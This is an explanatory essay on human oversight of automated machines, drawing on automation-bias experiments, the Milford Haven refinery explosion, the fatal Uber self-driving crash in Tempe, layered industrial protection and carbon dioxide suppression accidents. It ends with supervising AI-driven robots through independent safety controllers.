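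Students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If all events are equally serious, the aid is worth having. It does more harm than good if the events it gets wrong are more than 1.8 times as serious as the rest, for instance because it is good at spotting jammed conveyors and poor at spotting people. If the aid got only one event in 100 wrong and the students behaved the same way, the break-even figure would be about 24, but students might check even less with a more reliable aid.

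Trained professionals make these errors too, not only students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and made some of them accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been made so, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing instrument readings that had never appeared, so a supervisor's account of what was on the screen may mislead accident investigators.

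### Taking over with little practice

A supervisor who notices a failure may have to take the controls. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate whatever they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks, including those nobody knew how to automate. The operator also loses practice. A skilled operator brings an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions. After months of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. When a person has to take over, something is usually wrong with the process, so the job needs more skill than normal.

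The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Although this was against the rules, these operators may have kept their skills better than those who left the automation on.

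Her paper relies more on argument than on measurements, but researchers have since measured part of the problem in self-driving cars. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take back control when they felt ready. The drivers took about two to 26 seconds. The median was roughly 4.6 seconds after watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading.

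Drivers take over from an automated car faster in an emergency. A 2019 review of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of just under three seconds, and longer times when the driver was holding a phone or another device. Regaining full control takes longer still. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds before they were steering steadily again.

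In most of these experiments, the car alerted the driver to take over. When a machine doesn't detect its own failure, the supervisor has to notice it first, which could take any length of time. An excavator's remote supervisor also has to work out from a camera image which way the machine is facing and where the nearest worker is. Car takeover times are therefore probably a lower limit for construction machines, at least when the supervisor wasn't already watching the machine that failed.

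### 275 alarms in eleven minutes

Alarms, the obvious remedy for poor monitoring, fail when too many sound at once. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve that should have let liquid out of a processing column was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Operators kept feeding the column for hours. Liquid spilled into the flare system, which burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum meant to catch small amounts. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries, and there would probably have been more victims if it had not been a Sunday.

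In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. These included the alarm that mattered, for the high level in the drum. If the operators had split the alarms between them and spent only 30 seconds on each, they would have needed more than an hour.

*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, lists several causes besides the alarms: screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Each alarm concerned one part of the plant, and no display showed the operators that more liquid was going into the column than coming out.

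IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should have only as many alarms as the operator can effectively monitor, each with a documented response. Engineers still use a 1999 guide from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users. It recommends that an operator receive no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset. If the two operators at Milford Haven shared the alarms equally, each received about 125 in ten minutes.

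The same thing could happen in a control room for driverless machines. When a communications trailer fails, seven excavators may each set off three alarms, for a lost connection, a halt and an unfinished task, making 21 in all. The supervisor needs a single alarm that identifies the trailer as the cause.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to supervise it. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact.

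| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has detected nothing | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle and then expects it to stay in the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
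| 1.2 | Recognises an imminent collision but holds back the brakes for one second | Looks up shortly afterwards |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path because it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her. It then often treated her as stationary, although she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

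Uber deliberately delayed braking by one second because it feared that false detections would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the supervisor time to take over, but the software did not alert her that it was waiting. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was designed not to brake fully in that case, even to reduce the force of the impact.

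The Volvo also had its own emergency brakes, but Uber's system switched them off while it was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The emergency brakes prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations itself and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but even half that performance would have been far better than what happened.

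A streaming service's records show that Vasquez's account was playing a television programme throughout the drive. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that police found she was watching *The Voice*, a singing contest. Her lawyers later said she had only been listening to it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's own tablet, but its data showed no such activity. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

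An alert driver could almost certainly have stopped in time. Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the view. At that speed, a driver who took three seconds to react would have travelled 59 metres before braking and another 22 while braking hard, stopping about 25 metres short of her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

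Vasquez had driven this route in automatic mode 73 times, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Each car carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Uber banned phone use, but it checked the cabin videos only occasionally, usually after somebody reported a colleague. Even so, it caught 18 supervisors using phones in less than a year, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez, who had received a reward for her performance a few months earlier.

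The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the Uber test car operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also named the decision of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

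### Did Vasquez absorb the blame for Uber?

The criminal case was much narrower than the investigation, and only the driver, Vasquez, faced charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. That November, Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) reported that the county attorney had not decided whether to charge the driver. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser crime, and received three years of supervised probation.

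The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to an automated system, who is blamed when it fails even if they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the coverage blamed the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

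The Tempe crash fits only half of this description. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although she had not chosen to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking, delay braking by Uber's system or remove the second person from the car. But the description also says that the operator barely controls the system, and Vasquez could have stopped the car at any time by using the brake. She had about five seconds to notice Herzberg. It is hard to keep concentrating after half an hour of tedium, but she chose to play a television programme, which Uber's rules forbade.

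Still, Uber could have predicted that some supervisors would make that choice. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and Uber had caught 18 supervisors despite making very few checks. It was reasonable to hold Vasquez responsible for looking away, but much less reasonable that the people who had made one person's attention the only remaining safeguard faced no legal judgement. Prosecuting supervisors may not prevent many such deaths, since making the airline pilots accountable did not improve their checking.

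### Do oversight rules protect people or the machines?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms, such as those that help officials decide on welfare or bail. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it, and blame that person when it fails. Green thinks that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all, and then show by experiment that the proposed oversight works.

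A later experiment supports his first point. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review would have done little to protect applicants.

People in the loop can arguably be useful even if they correct few errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several other roles for them, such as slowing a process down or treating the people it affects with respect. This argument works well for welfare offices, where a claimant may want to explain herself to a human being, but it is weak for excavators, because a supervisor's respect does not protect a surveyor from being run over.

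Another reply is that Green's evidence comes from badly designed oversight. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that oversight can work if the supervisor has the power to intervene, understands enough about the system and the situation, can control their own behaviour and wants to do the job properly. Vasquez clearly had the power to intervene but lacked the self-control. The list helps to identify what is missing, but all four conditions have to hold at the same time.

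*The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects to treating people's variability mainly as a liability, because procedures, training and automation would seldom work without it. Uber's operation offers some support for this view. Supervisors told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, whom the software was not designed to expect, yet none of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber had recorded before Tempe involved a car hitting one. Supervisors probably prevented some collisions by braking in time. Accident investigations rarely count such successes because they start from a failure.

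Green's argument applies more strongly to some machine rules than to others. The Machinery Regulation requires a driverless machine to perform its safety functions whatever the supervisor does, so a manufacturer cannot use the supervisor to excuse a poor detector. Article 14 of the AI Act relies more on the supervisor. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Skitka tested almost exactly this kind of awareness in a second experiment, and it helped with only one of the two kinds of error.

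### Which remedies work?

In that experiment, 144 students did the same simulated flying task, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Some students received the usual instructions, some learned that they must verify all of the aid's output, and some also learned about automation bias and how to prevent it. The students who had learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions from the aid, about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by the group with the usual instructions. Neither the training nor anything else in the experiment significantly reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no alert. Adding the word "verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect on either kind of error.

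*A second reviewer* made no significant difference either. If a student working alone misses about 31% of the unannounced events, two students watching equally well and independently should both miss the same event less than 10% of the time, but the pairs did no better than single students. The partners also had arithmetic problems to solve, and each may have relied on the other. After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and had the second one record events as well as watch the road. A second person probably helps more if each has to reach a separate judgement before seeing the other's, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches. The reviewers at Kenwood High School, who correctly rejected the false gun alert, also had a specific picture to judge instead of a whole screen to watch.

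*Shorter shifts* have better support. Mackworth found that breaks, shorter watches and telling people how well they were doing all kept detection up. Amphetamines also worked for a while. Uber let its supervisors drive for up to four and a half hours without a break, nine times as long as Bainbridge's half hour. But breaks mainly help people who are trying to pay attention. Vasquez had been driving for only 39 minutes before the crash, and her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came in the first 16 minutes.

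*Attention monitoring* addresses that second group. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sounded a chime when the supervisor looked away for several seconds and sent a report to her manager. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, Vasquez would have heard it seven times in the three minutes before the crash. This is the most convincing remedy for what went wrong in Tempe, though no controlled trial shows how many crashes it prevents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, also found in 2024 that Tesla drivers learned how often the car would remind them to pay attention and did other things between reminders. A camera can detect where a supervisor is looking but not whether she is thinking about what she sees, and in a control room with several screens, even the direction of her gaze may reveal little about her attention.

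Fewer alarms would clearly have helped at Milford Haven, but the limits in the guidance come from engineering judgement more than from trials. Designers can safely merge several alarms that have the same cause. Making a detector less sensitive is riskier because it will miss more real dangers. In a 2007 experiment by Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley, false alarms hurt people's overall performance more than misses did, partly because people started to ignore true alarms as well. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) studies a similar question using a simulated drone and an imperfect collision-avoidance aid. A machine that can safely stop by itself can keep a sensitive detector without passing every false alarm to its supervisor.

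*Practice in manual control* has some direct evidence in its favor. In a 1996 study by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, volunteers who monitored an automated engine display during a simulated flight caught few of its failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more of the automation's failures. Thirteen years earlier, Bainbridge had suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that is impossible. An excavator supervisor, for example, could dig remotely for ten minutes each morning inside an empty, fenced area, which would maintain her skills and show her what the site looked like that day. Bainbridge also warned that the most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least experience of failures. Employers will be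 tempted to train these operators less.

*Inserted test events* make rare dangers seem more common. Airport scanners add images of guns and bombs to pictures of real luggage, and afterwards identify them to the screener as tests. Wolfe's results explain why this might work, and the employer can use the responses to track how many threats each screener misses. Bainbridge thought that artificially raising the rate of computer failures would be a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting the system. Her objection applies to faking a breakdown of the excavator's detector, but less to adding a picture of a kneeling worker to the camera feed. The software should reveal that the worker was a test only after the supervisor has pressed "stop" or missed him, because otherwise she may start to wonder whether a real worker is a test.

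## When is a machine safer if it acts without waiting for a person?

Breaks, cameras and practice make supervisors more attentive, but not much faster. If a hazard can develop within minutes, engineers usually have the machine protect people automatically and leave the supervisor the decisions that can wait. The refinery and nuclear power industries have worked out this division in detail, including how much a person's help adds to safety and how long the plant must stay safe without it.

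### An operator counts for a factor of ten

Refineries and chemical plants use *layer-of-protection analysis* to calculate how much protection they need. An engineer estimates how often a dangerous fault will occur and multiplies this by the probability that each protective layer fails when the plant needs it:

accident frequency = fault frequency × P₁ × P₂ × …

Suppose the level control on a petrol tank fails once in 10 years, and the company will accept an overflow only once in 10,000 years. Other protection must reduce the risk a thousandfold. If an alarm sounds and an operator can close the inlet valve, analysts usually assume that this protection fails one time in ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for checking whether a particular alarm justifies that assumption. Automatic protection must provide the remaining hundredfold reduction,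 for instance with a separate sensor that shuts the valve and fails no more than once in 100 demands. The result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year, or one in 10,000 years.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards*, which reports a survey of over 200 safety practitioners, found that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others credit them with a factor of up to 100. In the example, the automatic layer would have to supply the whole thousandfold reduction at the first kind of company but only a tenfold reduction at the second, which is much cheaper. A factor of 100 seems too generous. By a rough calculation from Skitka's figures, her students mishandled about 6% of the events that their aid announced correctly. That error rate supports a factor of ten but falls far short of 100, even before counting faulty sensors and stuck valves.

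Even the factor of ten applies only under certain conditions. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, lists enough time and the physical ability to act, and warns that the operator is almost always busy with something else when the alarm comes. If the petrol takes 20 minutes to rise from the alarm level to the brim, the operator can check the reading and send someone to the valve, but if a larger pump fills the same space in one minute, the alarm should get no credit for reducing risk. The same applies if the alarm is likely to arrive in a flood of others.

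The layers must also be independent. If the alarm and the automatic valve share a sensor that fails on one demand in 50, both fail together at least that often, and the tank overflows about once in 500 years however good the operator is. The operator can be a shared component too. Process Improvement Institute's *Human IPLs and HEP IPLs* (2026) analyses a plant where someone has to switch storage tanks before one runs low. The ordinary low-level alarm does not count as a protective layer, because the problem starts with the operator overlooking the level. A separate alarm from the safety system may count, since the operator then has more than 60 minutes to switch.

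The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* advises counting only one alarm per event as a protection layer in most cases, because a second alarm usually reaches the same person at the same screen. It makes an exception for a lorry driver who has his own alarm and can close his own valve.

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* adds that the operator's response should never be the last layer of protection. In the petrol example, the alarm sounds first, so the operator can solve the problem without shutting anything down. If the level keeps rising, the automatic valve closes even if the operator is still working on the problem.

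### Thirty minutes without the operator

Nuclear regulators set a minimum time during which a plant must protect itself without human action. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance for inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, states that "no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes" after a safety system starts, so safety systems should start automatically for any fault that needs a faster response. WENRA's *Safety Reference Level for Existing Reactors* (2020), from the association of western European nuclear regulators, has a similar rule but counts the 30 minutes from the fault, while the British regulator counts from when the operators learn of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

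ONR explains that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The 30-minute rule requires designers to build systems large enough to cope through that period. The figure is not based on measurements of how long operators need.

Suppose a tank can cool a reactor for 50 minutes after the alarm, and connecting a second tank takes 10 minutes. Even if operators can diagnose the fault in 12 minutes in a simulator, the designers can't assume in the safety analysis that they act before minute 30. The operators would then finish at minute 40, with 10 minutes to spare. If someone also has to walk 15 minutes to the valve, they would finish at minute 55, which is too late, and the designers would need a bigger tank or an automatic valve.

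Operators may do more than the analysis assumes, such as starting a safety system early or stepping in if it fails. But for those 30 minutes they should not be able to switch off or weaken a system that is working properly while the plant's signals still indicate that it is needed. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, shows why. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a misleading level reading convinced the operators that the reactor had too much water. Within minutes they cut back the flow, and part of the core melted.

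The rule suits complicated plants better than simple ones. ONR accepts that a crane driver may respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping. The supervisor of seven driverless excavators is more like a reactor operator than a crane driver, because she may be looking at another machine when the alarm sounds and first has to work out what has happened.

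### Stopping alone, starting with permission

In these practices, a machine may enter its safe state on its own, but a person must authorise it to leave. In a robot cell, the gate or light curtain triggers the stop, and a technician presses the reset button.

It is safer for a machine to stop on its own but restart only with a person's approval, partly because an unnecessary stop does much less harm than an unnecessary start. A stop may also have to happen within a fraction of a second, whereas a restart can nearly always wait until somebody has walked over to look, so the slowness of a human decision does little harm there.

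The Machinery Regulation allows machines to resume by themselves if they can do so safely. Two haul trucks drove off while operators were trying to board them, which shows why that condition matters.

Authorising a restart helps only if the person checks first. If dust on a scanner stops a machine 30 times a shift and the supervisor finds nothing wrong each time, she will probably start pressing "reset" without looking. False stops therefore carry some risk, and a contractor who cleans the scanner also makes restarts safer.

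### Machines that cannot simply stop

Stopping automatically is enough to make a machine safe only if it can do little harm once stopped. A crane that stops with a load in the air can still do harm. Its brake can hold the load for a while, but people may be standing underneath, and the crane cannot safely lower the load by itself unless it can detect what is below. It is sensible for the crane to stop automatically and for a person to choose where to put the load down.

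Even stopping all movement can be dangerous. When a tower crane is out of use, its crew normally leaves the arm free to turn with the wind, because a locked arm could catch a storm side-on and bring the crane down. The brake on the hook must still hold. A scrapyard crane with an electromagnet drops its load if the power fails, so it needs a battery to keep holding it.

A gas-fired furnace is safer if it shuts down without waiting for a person. If the flame goes out while gas keeps flowing, the furnace can fill with an explosive mixture, so a flame detector shuts off the gas within seconds. Relighting the furnace is more dangerous than shutting it down, and fans must first blow out any gas that remains.

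Cutting the power to an electric furnace full of molten metal stops the heating, but water must keep flowing through the cooling pipes. Otherwise the heat may damage them, and water that leaks into molten metal can cause a steam explosion. A nuclear reactor also needs cooling, because just after shutdown it still produces about 6 or 7% of its normal heat, or around 200 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 3,000. Automatic protection for such machines must keep the pumps running, so it can fail if power or water runs out.

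The safe state of a fire door combines two conditions: closed against the smoke, but unlocked for people trying to leave.

In all these cases the designers have to choose the least harmful state beforehand, sometimes a different one for each part of the machine. This takes longer than installing a stop button, but it is better than making a supervisor choose in ten seconds.

### A safeguard that can kill

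Carbon dioxide fire suppression is the hardest case, because the gas that puts out the fire can also kill people in the room. When a detector senses a fire, the system floods the room with carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant* (2000) gives 34% as the minimum design concentration for flooding a room. Above 17%, a person can lose consciousness and die within a minute.

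Owners accept this danger because carbon dioxide leaves no residue, does not conduct electricity, and works on burning liquids. A typical aluminium plant has about one fire a week in its rolling mills, and one aluminium company released the gas about 600 times a year, often from nozzles aimed at a single machine.

EPA found records of 51 incidents since 1975 in which such systems had killed 72 people and injured 145. Accidental releases during maintenance or testing were the largest cause. The count leaves out releases that hurt nobody, and it probably misses deaths during fires, which officials often record only as fire deaths, so it can't be used to work out the risk per release. But it does suggest that alarms and delays work better in a fire, which engineers designed them for, than when a technician bumps a valve. On one US Navy ship, a man fixing an overhead light slipped and stepped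 on the valve that released the gas.

### Thirteen people in Building 648

On 28 July 1998, 13 workers were switching off circuit breakers in an electrical building at a government laboratory in Idaho. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Type A Accident Investigation Board Report* (1998) describes how carbon dioxide discharged from the ceiling seconds after they opened the last of eight breakers. There was no fire, and no alarm sounded. The gas reached an estimated concentration of 50%, and the workers could not see through the white fog. Eight people felt their way out, and five collapsed inside. Colleagues held their breath and ran in to rescue three of them. Rescuers with breathing apparatus brought out the last two, one of whom died.

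The workers knew about the gas, and before the job they disabled the system electronically at its control panel. An operator asked whether they should also remove the electric control heads from the gas cylinders, which would have disconnected the system physically. Somebody assured him that disabling it at the panel was enough. A site procedure from 1982 required removing the heads, and crews had done so for other work earlier that year.

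The release bypassed the panel. The investigators concluded that the control heads had activated by themselves, possibly because of an electrical surge from the breakers. The alarm did not sound because it needed a valid signal from the fire system, and none came. A second alarm should have sounded when gas entered the pipes, where a mechanical device was meant to hold the gas back for 25 seconds. But someone had deleted that alarm's pressure switches from the design drawings in 1971, and a modification in 1997 did not add them. If the delay worked, the workers had 25 seconds to leave, but without an alarm they could not have known that.

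The power cut made the rescue harder. The exits were dark, and the nearest breathing apparatus was in a van behind an electric garage door whose hand chain did not work. Staff had disabled the backup generator's automatic start, and it took about five minutes to start the generator and open the door. The site had moved breathing apparatus out of the building in 1993, partly to save money.

A supervisor's approval could have prevented this accident only if it had physically controlled the gas. An electronic block is part of a control system and fails along with it. For this reason, American lockout rules already prohibited relying on push buttons and selector switches to isolate dangerous energy.

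### Valves, delays and permission to release

The main American standard now requires protection that does not depend on the fire panel. ORR Protection's *Fire Suppression Bulletin* (2019) lists additions that owners may have to make to existing systems: lockout valves, and alarms and time delays driven by the gas. Such an alarm sounds when gas flows through it, whatever caused the release, so it would have directly addressed the failure in Idaho.

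A lockout valve is better still, because it blocks the pipe while people are in the room, so they do not have to hear an alarm, recognise it and find the exit. The remaining risk is that somebody forgets to reopen the valve and leaves the room unprotected, so a switch signals its position to the control panel. The manufacturer Kidde says in a brochure that new and existing systems should have these valves, with rare exceptions.

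A fire can spread during the delay while people are leaving. For other extinguishing gases, committee text from NFPA (2024), the fire-protection association behind these standards, allows designers to omit the delay where fires grow very fast, such as in automated paint booths. But then a valve must lock the system out whenever anybody is inside. The reasoning is the same as for automatic security responses, because a mistaken release wastes some gas if the room is empty but could kill a painter working inside.

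Requiring a second detector can also reduce mistaken releases. UFGS, a set of model specifications for American government buildings, describes a system in which one smoke detector sounds the alarm, but the system releases the gas only after a second detector on a separate circuit triggers and a delay of up to 60 seconds passes. This protects against a single faulty detector. It helps less if the same cause triggers both, as a steam leak might, and it would not have helped in Idaho, where the release did not start with a detector.

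According to EPA, the international convention on safety at sea forbids ships from releasing fire-extinguishing gas automatically, except from systems aimed at one piece of equipment. In a typical engine-room fire, the crew leaves, closes the vents and doors, and counts heads. The captain or chief engineer then gives permission, and someone operates two separate controls to release the gas. In a Japanese parking tower, by contrast, the system sounds an alarm, waits at least 20 seconds and releases the gas by itself.

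Both arrangements are reasonable. People work in a ship's engine room, so a head count can save a life, and gas released before the vents are shut may escape without putting out the fire. However, the fire grows while the crew takes these steps. Few people enter a parking tower, and there may be nobody on duty to give permission.

Manual release does not prevent accidents during maintenance and testing either. Two people died on the cargo ship *Cape Diamond* during a test for which the crew should have left the engine room. The main valve had not closed fully, so more gas came out than expected. At least 24 of the 62 incidents that EPA found, including some from before 1975, were linked to ships or the sea. We can't tell which arrangement is safer without knowing how many systems there are at sea and on land.

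The 2000 report noted that the American standard did not limit the use of carbon dioxide in occupied areas. NFPA's *Standard on Carbon Dioxide Extinguishing Systems* (2024) now has a section on restrictions for normally occupied enclosures. The Idaho investigators had told the laboratory's contractor to examine whether it still needed these systems at all. The reactor that Building 648 once served had been shut down for 16 years, and the gas was there to protect electrical equipment.

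## Does supervision still work when an AI model runs the machine?

Engineers can choose a safe state or a stopping distance in advance because they know roughly what a conventional machine will do. A welding robot follows a programmed list of positions. Its supervisor can learn the whole cycle in a morning, and if the arm swings left where it has always swung right, she knows something is wrong.

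A *vision-language-action model* is an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that receives a picture of the scene, another from a camera on the robot's wrist, a reading of the arm's position, and an instruction such as "put the bag in the box". It returns a short series of small changes to the hand's position and angle, with commands for the gripper. The robot carries these out, and the cycle repeats with new pictures. Nobody lists the movements beforehand, and the model typically learns them from recordings of people steering a robot through the task.

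The supervisor of such a robot has no program to compare its movements with. If the arm swings left, it may be malfunctioning, or it may be moving a bag away from the wall of the bin to get a better grip. She can often judge whether the result is right only after the movement is over. Her corrections may not last either. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) note in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* that these models lack memory by design. So if she stops a robot halfway through a bad grasp, it may try the same grasp again when she restarts it.

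### Success rates from real factories

Zhu and colleagues, of Siemens, spent about two weeks in a factory in Erlangen, Germany, teaching a pair of robot arms one packaging job. The robot had to take a transparent bag containing a cable and a manual from a pile and push it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box so that the lid could still close. The team started with a ready-made model, Pi0.5, and trained it further on about ten hours of demonstrations, 2,535 in total. They also fixed the box and the bin in place and added lights so that the scene would vary less.

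The final success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failed attempts, some of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up several bags at once because it could not distinguish their edges. The study gives no overall success rate, but its percentages fit 13 failures in each of two trials with about 30 bags, which would put the success rate a little under 60%. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications*, measured a success rate of about 60% on simple grasping tasks with the related model Pi0. When an object had to be placed precisely, the error reached 2.2 centimetres.

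Companies report much higher rates. According to Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026), Xiaomi's humanoid robot succeeded in 90.2% of its attempts to handle nuts in a car factory in March 2026 and in 98% by July. People manage about 99%. The robot reached 90% on two newer tasks, one of which involves flexible panels. Леви reports in *Разработчики Xiaomi отправили парочку испытуемых на реальный завод* that the success rate in unusual situations rose from almost 37% to just over 63%.

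The Shanghai company Agibot claims a 99.99% success rate for a group of its robots that carried out more than 60,000 tasks in a factory in Nanchang, according to Lebanon24's *روبوتات صينية تنفّذ عشرات آلاف المهام داخل مصنع*. At that rate, about six tasks would have failed. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists a 99.4% success rate over 24 hours for a model called DYNA-1, but warns that companies report such rates themselves, under conditions they define.

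Humanoid robots can be slow, too. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, admits its Walker S2 humanoids are only 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker. A person also has to change the robot's hands between tasks.

Companies seldom publish how often somebody has to step in, which is what a supervisor would most like to know. Chip.pl points out that Xiaomi's figures leave it out. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives over 99% accuracy in placing parts and no interventions during a shift only as targets for its humanoid at BMW's South Carolina plant, though Леви reports both as results. The company reports more than 1,250 hours of running time and over 90,000 parts loaded. It also mentions "every intervention logged", so there were presumably some.

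The missing number makes a large difference. At 98% success and one cycle every 76 seconds, a robot fails about once an hour. If a person needs two minutes per failure, the fan-out formula gives about 32 robots per supervisor. If the robot also needs a small correction in one cycle out of ten, and the company counts those cycles as successes, it needs help about every ten and a half minutes, and one supervisor can look after only six robots.

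### A separate controller that can always brake

Since nobody can list everything the model will do, engineers put a separate, much simpler controller between the model and the motors. The model can only propose movements, and the controller enforces limits on speed, force and area. This design is called *runtime assurance*, and the controller is often called a shield or a safety filter. If the model cannot change the controller, a factory can replace the model without proving from scratch that the arm will not hit anyone.

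Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe a shield for a robot arm that shares its space with people. It works as follows:

1. The robot starts at a standstill, which counts as its safe state.
2. The model proposes a movement. The shield plans one small step of that movement, followed by a braking manoeuvre that keeps to the same path and ends in a complete stop.
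3. The shield calculates all the space that the arm could occupy before it stops, and all the space that each part of a nearby person's body could reach in the same time. It assumes that people move no faster than a set speed, such as 1.6 metres per second.
4. If the two spaces do not overlap, the step passes. If they overlap, the shield works out whether the arm could trap the person against something or would only push them. The step still passes if the arm's energy is below the injury limit for that kind of contact and that part of the body.
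5. If the step passes, the arm carries it out. If it fails, the arm performs the last braking manoeuvre that passed. The shield then repeats the calculation for the next step.

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) explains why the shield can protect people indefinitely. The arm takes a step only if the shield has already checked a way to stop afterward, so that stop remains available whatever the model proposes next.

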